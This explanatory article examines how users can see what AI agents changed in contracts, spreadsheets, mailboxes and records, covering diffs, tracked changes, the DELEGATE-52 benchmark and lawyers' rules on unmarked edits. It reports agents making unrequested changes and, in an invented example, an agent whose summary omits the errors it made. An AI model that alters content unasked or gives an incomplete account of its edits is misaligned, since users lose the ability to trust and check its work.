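# Showing non-technical users what an AI agent changed in documents, spreadsheets, mailboxes and records

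## What must be shown when an AI agent changes documents, spreadsheets, mail or records?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting in software. It may rewrite a clause in a contract, fill in a budget spreadsheet, send an email or update a customer's entry in a sales database. An instruction like "update the budget" leaves most of the steps open, so the person who gives it also delegates many small decisions to the agent. Afterwards, that person needs a way to find out how their files and accounts have changed.

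Software developers have had diffs for decades. A diff is a list of the differences between two versions, computed by software. Office workers more often get a change description, which is a statement in ordinary sentences of what changed, written by a colleague or by the agent itself. A diff contains every difference the program can detect, wanted or not, while a change description contains only what its writer noticed and thought worth mentioning.

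The reader of either is mostly looking for unwanted changes. An unwanted change is one that the user did not ask for or would reject on seeing it, whether or not the agent did the requested task. *RevGuard* (2026), a paper on safer document editing, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent has to change the title of a jointly written paper. Before the agent finishes, a co-author rewrites part of the text. The agent then saves its own older copy with the new title, so the title is right and the file compiles, but the co-author's work is lost. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures failure against what the user expected, since an agent can pass its developer's tests and still fail the person who delegated the work.

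### Why a line diff suits code

Suppose an agent has to correct an invoicing program that ignores quantities. The diff might look like this:

```
  def invoice_total(items, discount):
-     subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
+     subtotal = sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)
      subtotal = round(subtotal, 2)
-     return subtotal - discount
+     return subtotal
```

A minus sign marks a line found only in the old version, and a plus sign marks a line found only in the new one. The marked lines show the requested correction and, just below it, an unwanted change that removed the customer's discount.

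Marking changed lines works for code because of how programmers write and store it. Lines are short and usually hold one instruction each, so a marked line shows roughly one decision. Lines stay in order unless someone has a reason to move them. The text determines most of what the program does, although data, settings and other files (which have their own diffs) can also affect it. The file is normally kept in a version-control system, which records who made each change and can restore the old version.

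### Where the line diff breaks down

A paragraph of prose is often stored as one long line, so if an agent changes "may" to "shall", a plain line diff prints the whole paragraph twice and the reader has to find the changed word. A moved paragraph appears as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. A Word file is a compressed bundle of files that holds styles, comments and numbering as well as text, so a line diff can't compare it directly. Word processors therefore use tracked changes, which mark edits inside the sentence. Even then, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but takes up less space on the page than a corrected postal address.

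A spreadsheet cell can have both a formula and a displayed value. If an agent corrects one exchange rate, four hundred displayed amounts may change, though the agent edited only one cell. An agent can also replace a formula with the number it currently yields, which looks the same on screen until next month's figures come in and the number does not update. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) include such a case from their test of office agents. The values were correct, but the test's operator reported that an AVERAGE formula had become a constant.

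A mailbox hardly has versions. It stores messages, each with a folder, labels and a read or unread mark. New mail arrives while the agent is working, so a comparison of before and after would mix the agent's actions with everyone else's. Sending is a different kind of change because its effect lies outside the mailbox. The recipient will still have the message even if the user restores the mailbox to yesterday's state.

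In a customer database, the problem is often that the agent changed the wrong record. A record is a set of named fields, and a change to a field may look sensible even though it belongs in another record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a constructed retail test in which two customers matched the same lookup. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents wrote to that customer's account and leaked its data. A before-and-after view of only the edited field would not reveal either problem.

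### Five facts a display has to give

In any medium, the user needs to know what changed, what it said before and after, where the change is, who or what made it, and whether they can undo it. A programmer gets the first three from the diff and the rest from the version-control system. An office worker usually has to collect this information from several places, if it is available.

Take an invented case. An account manager at a cleaning company tells an agent that a customer, Harbour Dental, will pay €2,400 a month from January instead of €2,150, and will get 30 days to pay instead of 15. The agent is to update the contract, next year's budget and the customer record, and to confirm by email. It reports back: "I've updated the contract, budget and customer record with the new terms and emailed Harbour Dental to confirm." The five facts look like this:

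| | Contract | Budget sheet | Email | Customer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Monthly fee and payment clause | Twelve monthly amounts and the yearly total | A new message went out | Payment term |
| From what to what | €2,150 to €2,400; "15 days after acceptance and receipt of a valid invoice" to "30 days after acceptance" | 2,150 to 2,400 in each month; total from a formula yielding 25,800 to a typed 28,800 | No message before; now a confirmation that quotes the new clause | 15 days to 30 days |
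| Where | Clauses 4 and 7 of the current draft | Sheet "2027", cells C9 to N9, and O9 | Harbour Dental's accounts department | The record of Harbour Dental Supplies, another company |
| By whose action | The agent, through the manager's account | The agent, through the manager's account | The agent, in the manager's name | The agent, through the manager's account |
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, by restoring the earlier draft | Yes, but restoring the whole file would discard colleagues' later edits | No; the manager can only send a correction | The field, yes; any reminder the system has already sent on the strength of it, no |

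Three things have gone wrong, and none of them appears in the agent's own sentence. The contract has lost its invoice condition, a kind of error Wu and Wu also found in their tests. The yearly total no longer updates when the monthly amounts change, and the wrong company now has 30 days to pay. Users can see the first two errors only in the old and new values, and the third only in the location.

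The last two rows matter for different reasons. If the system logs the edit under the manager's name alone, nobody will be able to tell in March whether the manager or the agent made it. The email did exactly what the request called for, but it is the item the manager most needs to see soon because the shortened clause has already gone to the customer.

### DELEGATE-52: how much damage models do

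Those slips are made up, but researchers at Microsoft have measured how much damage models do to documents they edit repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, covering 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, subtitles and music notation.

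Grading an edit normally requires a correct answer, and preparing those for 52 fields would be very expensive. The researchers avoided this with a round trip. A model gets a document and an editing instruction, and then, in a fresh session, gets its own result and the inverse instruction. In one task, it splits a charity's ledger into separate files by expense category, and then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original. The model M turns the original document *s* into *t* = M(*s*; forward instruction) and then into *ŝ* = M(*t*; backward instruction). The score is the similarity of *s* and *ŝ*, which is 1 if nothing went missing or changed. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous result, and always compares the outcome with the original.

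The similarity score measures meaning more than wording. For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the document into its parts. A recipe's score depends 40% on ingredients, 40% on steps and 20% on tips, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing it as 0.2 kg does not change it. The 310 test environments use real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), with five to ten editing tasks each. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it does not need.

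Every one of the 19 models lost content. These are some of the April 2026 scores, in percent of the original preserved, with the share of runs that suffered at least one loss of ten points or more in a single round trip:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe loss by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
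| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 averaged a loss of about 50%. Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores 98% after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that threshold in Python. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on natural prose. So programmers, who have the best displays of changes, also had the least damage to their files.

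In individual runs, a model would get through several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Such severe losses account for at least 80% of the total damage, and the stronger models had them later and less often. Averaging across runs makes the decline look gradual. So even after a few clean edits in a row, a user has little basis for trusting the next one.

The kind of damage also changed with the quality of the model. Among the weakest models, 70–73% of the loss was deletion, which a user may notice because the document gets shorter. For the two Claude 4.6 models, deletion accounted for only 22–27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Another model can't easily be relied on to find such errors. When GPT 5.4 rated the similarity of documents of roughly equal length, its ratings correlated only moderately (0.47) with the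 domain-specific scores and tended to be too generous.

### How far the simulation carries over

DELEGATE-52 is a stress test. Nobody looks at the document between edits, and many tasks reorganise all of it, which is harder than changing one clause. In a smaller comparison, GPT 5.4 also did worse when the edits varied, keeping 66.9% of the content after ten round trips, against 87.1% when it repeated a single type of edit. However, the documents were short, and GPT 5.4 did worse on longer ones, keeping 59.9% with documents of 10,000 tokens, against 91.4% with 1,000.

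The round-trip test works only for edits that have an inverse, and it does not show whether the forward or the backward edit caused the damage. If a model does only half of what an instruction requires, the result may be easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues judged about one step in six to be only partly done, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the models did. The benchmark contains only plain-text files, with no Word files, mailboxes or customer databases.

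The study's handling of tools is its most disputable part. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the changed files in full. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a basic harness, the software through which a model acts, with commands for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse, by about six points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was simple. In a follow-up note, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, they add that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but they give no figures for how much.

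*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that the tools and guidance given to an AI model can greatly affect how well it edits documents. The test set 210 tasks on real Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and checked both the requested edits and the content that should have stayed the same. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed menu of document commands and 67.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with written guidance on each file format. Even in Codex, it failed about a third of the tasks. One recurring failure in the test was what the paper calls destructive editing, where the agent makes a local edit but breaks formulas, styles or tables.

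### Newer models

The DELEGATE-52 scores will be out of date by now. In the sixteen months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, the score rose from 14.7% to 71.5%. There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 results for later models, so the evidence on them has to come from other tests.

The most informative results are Wu and Wu's, from September 2026, for three products, including Codex with a model labelled gpt-6-sol. On 50 small edits to single files, Codex made every requested change but failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet named "Lists" had become visible. That may be harmless or embarrassing, depending on what is on the sheet. On the 50 hardest tasks, which each involve a workbook, a slide deck and a document, none of the three products passed once. The problem is less severe than this result suggests, because an output had to pass every automatic check, some checks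 may reject acceptable alternatives, and no independent human graders reviewed the outputs. The products also missed many of the updates they were supposed to make on these tasks, so the eight failures on small edits, where all the requested work was correct, are better evidence about unwanted changes.

*WordInferBench* (November 2026) also scores the requested edits to Word files separately from everything else. A file passes the second score only if the checking program finds no difference in any object it examines outside the target. Users have no such program, so they have to notice unrequested changes themselves. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced agent users to rate different kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers drew the failures from Reddit forums that discuss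 coding heavily. Participants who had never experienced a given failure, but thought it plausible, rated it as less noticeable than did those who had experienced it.

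## How do tracked changes and document comparison work, and where do they mislead?

A word processor can mark up a document by recording each edit as someone makes it, or software can compare two finished versions and mark the differences. Both methods usually show changes as underlined and struck-through text, so readers can easily mistake one for the other.

### Recording and comparing

Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* explains that Word marks edits only while Track Changes is on, and that turning it off leaves existing marks in place. A "Just Mine" setting limits tracking to one user's edits, so a colleague's edits can go unmarked even in a document with many marks. Word stores each mark in the file, around the text it applies to. In the published standard for Word files, which docx4java reproduces online, a recorded insertion has an identifier, but the author and time are optional.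 A program that writes the file can enter any name as the author.

Document comparison needs only the two versions, not a record of the edits. Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option* describes how the user picks an original and a revised document, and Word creates a third that shows the differences as tracked changes. Lawyers check drafts this way even when the other side has a duty to mark its changes. However, two finished versions contain no evidence of who made an edit or when. Microsoft's *_Application.CompareDocuments Method*, a reference page for programmers, lists a setting for the name Word puts on the differences, so the name beside a mark in a comparison doesn't establish who made the edit.

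### Agents that edit the file from outside Word

Track Changes records edits made through the word processor, but an agent may edit a file without opening that program. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose how to edit Word files. The options included Word's own window, its macro language and python-docx, a programming library that writes the file directly. Word can record edits that an agent makes through the window or a macro, but not those made with python-docx. *WordInferBench* describes agents that unzipped the Word file, changed the text inside and zipped it up again. When they did this badly, Word could fail to open the file or silently discard the edit.

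Such edits appear as tracked changes only if the agent adds the marks itself. Anthropic's *docx skill*, a set of instructions for its model Claude, explains how to add them. An early version required tracked changes for legal, academic, business and government documents. A later version, reproduced on Tessl's *docx* page, lacks that rule but includes a program that checks for text the agent changed without marking, a mistake the instructions call "easy to do by accident and invisible in the accepted view". Agents that work inside Word, such as Copilot and Claude's add-in, can use Word's own tracking.

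A partly marked file is more dangerous than an unmarked one. If a contract comes back with no marks at all, most people will suspect that tracking was off. If it comes back with eleven neat tracked changes, they will probably review those eleven and stop. Running a comparison will bring out a twelfth, unmarked edit, but Word first offers to accept any tracked changes in the two files, so all twelve then look alike. To isolate the unmarked edit, the user can make a copy of the agent's file, reject every tracked change in it and compare the copy with the original. The two should now match, and any remaining difference is something the agent changed without recording it. (If the original already had tracked changes, the user has to reject them in both files.)

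Document comparison works only if the user still has the original. If the agent saves over the file, the user has to rely on a backup or the storage service's version history.

### How software aligns two versions

Most comparison methods are based on finding the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other words come in between. The software leaves those words unmarked and marks everything else as deleted or inserted.

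Take a short payment clause, in which the agent has changed two words:

- Old: The Client shall pay within 30 days
- New: The Client may pay within 60 days

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old clause and the first j words of the new one. Then:

```
L(i, 0) = L(0, j) = 0
L(i, j) = L(i-1, j-1) + 1              if old word i equals new word j
L(i, j) = max( L(i-1, j), L(i, j-1) )  otherwise
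```

The first line covers an empty text, which has no words in common with anything. If the two current words match, they extend the best result for the words before them by one. If they differ, they cannot both end the common series, so the program leaves out one or the other and keeps the better result. It fills in a table row by row, with the old clause down the side and the new one across the top:

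| | (none) | The | Client | may | pay | within | 60 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| shall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| within | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

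The number in the bottom right corner shows that five words survive. To find out which, the program walks back from that corner. "Days" matches "days", so it keeps the word and moves diagonally to the cell for "30" and "60". These differ, and the cells to the left and above both contain 4, so it steps left, which marks "60" as inserted, and then up, which marks "30" as deleted. It keeps "within" and "pay", treats "may" and "shall" the same way as the numbers, and keeps "Client" and "The". With deletions in square brackets and insertions in braces, the result is:

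```
The Client [shall] {may} pay within [30] {60} days
```

Each clause has seven words and five are kept, so there are two deletions and two insertions. No correct markup of these clauses could have fewer. The full table gets large for long documents. Comparing two 5,000-word versions takes 25 million cells. Programs therefore often use a faster method that Eugene Myers published in 1986, which takes few steps when the versions are nearly the same. Word's own method is proprietary and may differ in its details.

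The unit of comparison also affects how easy the changes are to read. Word compares whole words by default but can also compare characters. If someone replaces "shall" with "may", a strict character comparison would show "sh" deleted, "m" inserted, "a" kept, "ll" deleted and "y" inserted, which is accurate but almost unreadable.

The method works very well on this clause. But it finds a short series of edits that turns the old text into the new one, and these may not be the edits the agent made. It also gives every word the same weight, although changing "shall" to "may" turns the client's duty to pay into an option.

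### Moved text

A common subsequence has to keep its order, so a program that relies on one can't match a moved paragraph in both places. If a contract has clauses on fees, liability and notices, and the agent moves the fees clause to the end, the program can match the other two clauses but marks the fees clause as deleted at the top and inserted at the bottom. If the clause has 100 words, the reader sees 200 marked words although the wording is the same. If the agent also changed 30 days to 60 in the clause, the reader has to find the old number in the struck-through block and the new one in the underlined block, perhaps pages apart. The program may also mark the wrong clause. When a long clause and a short one swap places, it marks the short one, whichever of them the agent moved.

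A recording could avoid this because the word processor is running when the move happens. The file format has a special mark for moves that links the old and new places by a shared name. According to Microsoft's *Advanced Track Changes Options*, Word by default tracks text that a user cuts and pastes elsewhere, marking it with a double strikethrough and a double underline.

Users report that Word can still mark moved text as a deletion and an insertion. In Microsoft Learn's *Word 2016 Tracking Changes* (2017), this happened to a user who had the setting for tracking moves on. Stefan Blom, a volunteer expert on Microsoft's forum, answered that as far as he knew, Word recognised a move only when the user shifted a whole paragraph with a keyboard shortcut. In *comparison tool incorrectly recognizes moves*, Borchardt (2026) compared two nearly identical documents and found most of the moved text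 marked as additions and deletions. Blom replied in April 2026 that Word also recognised a move when the user dragged a whole paragraph with the mouse. These individual reports don't show how often the problem occurs, but users can't rely on Word to mark a move as a move. Agents that write their own marks are unlikely to do better, since Anthropic's main instructions describe only insertion and deletion marks.

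Some comparison programs look for moves by searching the deleted and inserted text for similar passages. In a comment on LibreOffice's *Bug 95357: TRACK CHANGES* (2017), a user who works with legal documents describes two problems with this in Workshare, a comparison product. Contracts repeat the same phrases in many places, so Workshare sometimes reported a move when someone had deleted a common phrase from one clause and added it to another. It also could not treat text as both moved and edited, and split such passages into a confusing mixture. A false move may do more harm than a missed one, because a reader who sees a move will tend to assume that the substance is unchanged, when one clause has lost a condition and another has gained it.

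### Regenerated text

A person who wants to change a number in a paragraph usually types over the number. A language model often writes the whole paragraph again, and the wording may drift as it does so. Suppose a user asks an agent to put this clause into plainer English:

- Old: Within 30 days of receipt, the Client shall pay each undisputed invoice.
- New: Undisputed invoices are payable by the Client no later than 45 days after they arrive.

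The user asked for new wording but not for 15 more days. The longest common subsequence is now just "the Client". "Days" is also in both versions, but it comes before "the Client" in one and after it in the other, so the program can't keep all three words. Out of 12 old words and 15 new ones, it marks 10 as deleted and 13 as inserted. The two that matter, "30" and "45", are marked the same way as the other 21. In a contract with forty such clauses, the display shows every change but is little help in finding the important ones.

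Comparison programs can also mark an entire paragraph as deleted and replaced when the edits were small, which hides the individual changes. A user of LibreOffice, a free office suite, reports in Ask LibreOffice's *track changes vs compare documents* that this sometimes happened. In Microsoft Learn's *comparing documents and paragraph breaks*, a Word user describes two or three dozen such blocks in some documents. The Word user worked around this by adding a paragraph break to the original at each trouble spot, running the comparison again and then removing the breaks.

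Anthropic tried to prevent the problem by asking Claude, in its early instructions, to mark only the text that changes. To change "The term is 30 days" to 60 days, the instructions label marking only the number as good, and deleting the whole sentence and reinserting it with "60" as bad. If an agent does replace the whole sentence, a fresh comparison will usually show only the number as changed, because the program can align the identical wording around it. It can't do this for the plain-English clause, where the wording is different.

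### Alignment by meaning

Software can also match passages that mean roughly the same thing. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, compares this with string matching, which looks only for identical words. The software splits both versions into sentences and scores how similar the old sentences are to the new ones, often using a language model's numerical representation of their meaning. It pairs the best matches, and may match one old sentence to two new ones. Within each pair, it then links corresponding phrases and treats the rest as inserted or deleted.

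In the survey's example, a writer replaces "went on to conduct" with "performed". String matching marks the whole old phrase as deleted, while alignment by meaning marks only "went on to" as deleted and links "conduct" with "performed". In the payment clause, alignment by meaning could link "Within 30 days of receipt" with "no later than 45 days after they arrive". A display could then show the two phrases side by side, which would make the changed number much easier to see.

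With string matching, removing the insertions and restoring the deletions gives back the old text exactly, so no changed word in the compared text can go unmarked. Alignment by meaning loses this guarantee because it depends on a model's judgement of what corresponds to what, and Lan and colleagues warn that mistakes in the early steps carry through to the later ones. Their example also links "simulations" with "experiments" as equivalent, which a scientist might dispute. "Receipt" and "acceptance" are similarly close in a contract, but swapping them can change the day payment is due. It therefore seems safer to use the links to arrange the changes on the page than to hide changes that look equivalent. The studies in the survey mostly use alignment to label why writers make edits, so they don't establish that it helps readers find unwanted changes faster.

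### Formatting changes

With formatting, users tend to get either too many marks or none. By default, Word includes formatting changes in both tracked changes and document comparisons. If an agent reapplies a style to sixty paragraphs, the margin may fill with sixty notes, and a deleted "not" is easy to miss among them. The user can hide formatting marks with one click, but that also hides the few that matter, such as a mark showing that the agent applied strikethrough formatting to a clause.

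Other changes barely show on the page. Park and colleagues describe an agent that typed bullet characters in front of some lines without creating a list. The page looks much the same, but Word doesn't treat the lines as a list. If an agent types the clause numbers in a contract this way, they won't update when someone inserts a clause. In another task, an agent put an invisible character into an equation.

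How often agents change things they were not asked to touch depends heavily on the test. The best system in *WordEval*, Claude Code with Opus 5, produced 59 valid but incorrect files in 642 tasks. Park and colleagues classed only four of these as off-target changes and one as an unrequested change. But they created short documents for the test and checked only selected properties in each task. *WordInferBench* used real documents from the web and examined more of the surrounding content. Claude Code with the older Opus 4.6 left that content intact in 90.6% of tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 55.7%. These percentages cover all tasks, so some of the failures may be files that the agent never delivered or that would not open.

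If the marks are too noisy, an alternative is to look at the pages before and after the edit. Anthropic instructs Claude to turn a finished Word file into page images and inspect them. One experiment in *WordInferBench* tested how much such an inspection can find. For each of 280 pairs of documents, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of up to three pages that differed and asked it to select which of 81 formatting attributes on a checklist had changed. They compared its answers with the differences that a program had read from the files.

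About three quarters of the changes the model reported were real (precision 0.740), but it found only about a third of the changes that were there (recall 0.351). It usually noticed changes to colour and bold type, and often missed changes to fonts, line spacing, paragraph spacing and shadow settings. The test was easier than normal checking because the model had both versions and a list of possible answers. But the researchers had made the changes by resetting one object's formatting to its defaults, and some of the effects were barely visible. A user might not care about a slightly different shadow, though a change in line spacing can push a signature onto another page.

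The experiment tested a model, so its recall figure isn't an estimate of the share of changes an office worker would notice. The study's human data come from a different task, in which nine annotators edited the documents by hand. They got 76.9% of the individual attributes right but completed only 42.5% of the tasks in full, because they tended to overlook some of the attributes they had to change. People comparing two finished pages might do better or worse.

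## What do lawyers' rules say about unmarked changes, and what follows for AI editing?

Lawyers have long worked with documents that other people have changed. When two companies negotiate a contract, their lawyers send the draft back and forth, usually with a redline, a copy that marks every difference from the earlier draft. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), a law review note on AI in contract negotiation, calls each exchange a "turn of the redlines". Redlines save lawyers a lot of reading. If a 50-page contract goes through six drafts, a lawyer who rereads each one reads 300 pages, while a lawyer who trusts the redlines reads 50 pages once and then only the marked passages.

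This works only if the redline is complete. An unmarked change is in text that the recipient has already approved and has no reason to read again. Recipients can run their own comparison, but a signed paper copy is harder to compare than a Word file. Courts and bar associations, the professional bodies for lawyers, have therefore had to decide who is at fault when a recipient misses an unmarked change.

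### A release that looked like the original

The clearest case is *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. John Hand, a lawyer who had worked for Dayton-Hudson since 1967, lost his job in 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up any legal claims against it. Hand typed a new release that gave up all claims "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". Everything else matched the original, including the headings, the punctuation, the model of typewriter and the way the outline of his benefits was attached. A company official signed it, and Hand later sued for age discrimination and breach of contract.

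The judges held that Hand committed fraud by not telling Dayton-Hudson about his changes. Under Michigan law, silence can be fraud when the circumstances call for disclosure, so the court did not need to find that he had said anything false. Hand had admitted in a sworn statement that he wanted to "turn the tables" on the company.

The judges then had to decide what the contract said. Courts can reform a contract, which means rewriting it to match what was agreed, but generally only when both sides were mistaken about its contents. Michigan law makes an exception when one side was mistaken and the other acted fraudulently. The court therefore enforced the release that the company thought it was signing, and Hand lost claims he had never meant to give up. One of the three judges, Harry Wellford, doubted that Michigan law went this far. He was sure only that the company could have cancelled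 the release and recovered its $38,000, but he accepted the result because of Hand's conduct.

### Should the company have read it?

Dayton-Hudson could have avoided the dispute by reading the release before signing it, and courts normally hold people to contracts they sign unread. The Sixth Circuit accepted that rule but held that it does not protect someone who tricked the other side into not reading. Hand had copied the original so carefully that the official had no reason to expect a change.

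A dispute involving the fashion company Chanel went the other way. Adams, in *Making Sneaky Changes to a Contract Before Signing It*, describes how a dismissed employee retyped a page of her release in the same font, changing "including" to "excluding" just before a list that began with discrimination claims. Chanel paid her $14,940 and said it had not noticed the change. The two sides disagreed about whether she had flagged it with a yellow sticky note. When she sued for discrimination, the court refused to dismiss the case because an employee has to give up discrimination claims knowingly and voluntarily, and the edit showed that she meant to keep hers. The court's reasoning did not depend on Chanel's failure to read the page.

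Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thinks it unrealistic to expect companies to search every signed page for signs of deceit. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, who had handled nearly 400 deals a year, compared versions and checked every change whenever the other side controlled the document. That is a fair point, and software has made such checks much easier than they were in 1982. But it does not really address the Sixth Circuit's exception, which depends on what the sender did to discourage reading, not on how much work reading would have been.

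Two other commenters discussed a contract clause in which each side promises that it marked all its changes. One was reluctant because people use Word's tracking badly and can change a document without the other side seeing a mark. He suggested that the promise cover only changes made between the last exchanged draft and the signed copy, when the recipient can no longer easily run a comparison.

### A redline that missed a change by accident

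Hand acted on purpose, but in 2013 the ethics committee of the State Bar of California considered what happens when a lawyer's redline is wrong by mistake. In its hypothetical, a buyer pays $5 million for a company, and the seller promises not to compete afterwards. The 50-page draft assigns $3 million of the price to the company and $2 million to the promise. Under a clause near the end, if the seller breaks the promise, the buyer can recover only the $2 million.

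The seller's lawyer deliberately cuts the $2 million to $1, which makes the promise almost worthless. He doesn't mean to hide the change, but his redline fails to mark it. He later notices the omission and tells his client, who instructs him to keep quiet, and the parties sign.

The committee's answer depends on what the lawyer knew at each stage. Making a faulty redline on purpose would have been deceit, but his error was unintentional, so he had done nothing unethical before he found the defect. In the final text, which Ezel's *CABAR 2013-05-20* reproduces, failing to correct the error after that "might be conduct that constitutes deceit, active concealment and/or fraud", depending on the facts. The committee was firmer in an earlier draft, the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, where it wrote that the same failure "is conduct that constitutes deceit, active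 concealment, and possibly fraud".

The duty begins when the lawyer discovers the unmarked change, because deceit requires knowledge. By sending a redline, he in effect tells the other side where the changes are. If he believes the redline is complete, an omission is only a mistake, but once he learns of it, staying silent maintains a false belief that he created. The committee cited California cases holding that people who choose to speak must not leave out facts that qualify what they said, even if they had no duty to speak. The lawyer also owes his client confidentiality, so he can't simply call the buyer's lawyer. If the client forbids disclosure and silence would be unethical, he may have to withdraw.

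The committee compared this with a case in which the buyer's own lawyer changes the amount to $1, apparently in response to a comment about tax, and overlooks the effect. The seller's lawyer may then stay silent, because he did nothing to cause the mistake. Copying errors are an exception. In the American Bar Association's view, a lawyer who sees that the other side has accidentally left out an agreed term must point it out (Duhl, *The Ethics of Contract Drafting*, 2010).

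The buyer's lawyer typed the $1 himself, so he did not need a mark to find it. He missed its effect on a clause many pages away that nobody had edited. Even a perfect redline would have marked the number but not that clause. An agent's user can likewise miss it when a small, visible edit changes the meaning of text elsewhere.

### What professional standards require

The California opinion is advisory, and the state has since revised the rules it interpreted. Bar associations elsewhere have taken a similar position. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Failure to disclose material alteration of document by lawyer* (1996) concerns an injured railway worker whose lawyer received a release covering all possible claims. The lawyer had it retyped to cover only the claim under discussion and returned it, signed, without comment. The association's committee had no objection to the change, since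 the parties had never explicitly agreed on a broader release, but it did object to the lawyer's silence, which seemed designed to make the railway's lawyer think he was getting his own form back. The committee called this "sharp practice" at the very least, and possibly deceit.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, addresses unmarked changes in its *Standards for Professional Conduct Within the Seventh Federal Judicial Circuit*. Lawyers exchanging drafts are to identify changes from earlier drafts in the draft itself or bring them explicitly to the other side's attention. California's civility guidelines, posted online by the Riverside Superior Court, similarly call for a lawyer who modifies a document to identify the change clearly and point it out. Neither text requires tracked changes, so a cover note listing every edit would do. Both are voluntary, and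 the Seventh Circuit's standards expressly rule out their use as a basis for penalties.

In 2018, the same court publicly reprimanded a school board's lawyer for careless changes to a brief. She had permission to refile it with parts of the appendix blacked out, but her new version also changed points of fact and law in the main text. The court ordered her to refile the original with only the redactions. She filed another version the same day and described it as identical apart from those redactions, but the opposing lawyers found more changes. She had picked a file called "final appellee" without checking it against the original. The judges noted that a word processor's comparison feature would easily have caught the mistake. They did not find that she meant to deceive anyone, and they chose a reprimand over a heavier penalty partly because no written rule barred changes to a brief after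 filing.

That case is probably closer to AI editing than Hand's is. An agent that reports "I only corrected the formatting" makes the same kind of claim as the lawyer did, and comparing the edited version with the original is an easy way to test it.

### When the unmarked edits come from AI

A similar problem reached the Connecticut Supreme Court in 2026. In *Kosel Equity, LLC v. Mark MacGregor, et al*, Gottlieb (2026) told the court that he had used ChatGPT to organise and format a brief, remove repeated arguments and stay within the word limit. He "did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes to the brief" before he filed it in January. He found out a month later from a brief filed by outside organisations, and contacted the court the next day. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026) reports that some of the changes altered legal arguments. Law360's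 *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs* reports that the court attributed seven errors to negligence and ordered the lawyer to take further training.

Gottlieb's firm now has more than one lawyer review such briefs, focusing on citations and quotations. Comparing the text that went into ChatGPT with the text that came out would be a more direct safeguard. In a shortened and reorganised brief, a reviewer could miss a changed quotation among hundreds of other marked changes. But quotations are supposed to stay exactly as they were, so a program could list only the quotations that had changed.

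Having other models check the text is less reliable. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" a brief, and 21 of its 23 case quotations were fabricated. Mixon writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer had also run the brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to CLM, an association for insurance and litigation professionals, the lawyer later conceded that he had not read the briefs before filing them. The court fined him $10,000. It also refused to award the other side its legal fees, in part because that side had not spotted the fabrications either, according to a law blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). So failing to check can be costly for the recipient, even when the sender is clearly at fault.

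Recent bar guidance puts the responsibility on the lawyer who uses the AI. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires lawyers to review and approve all outputs, and to oversee an agent more closely the more autonomy they give it. It lists revising court documents over several rounds as an example of agentic work, but it does not mention redlines or tracked changes. This leaves open whether a lawyer should reread the whole document or check a comparison with the earlier version. There seems to be no bar opinion yet on how to mark or review an AI's edits to a contract.

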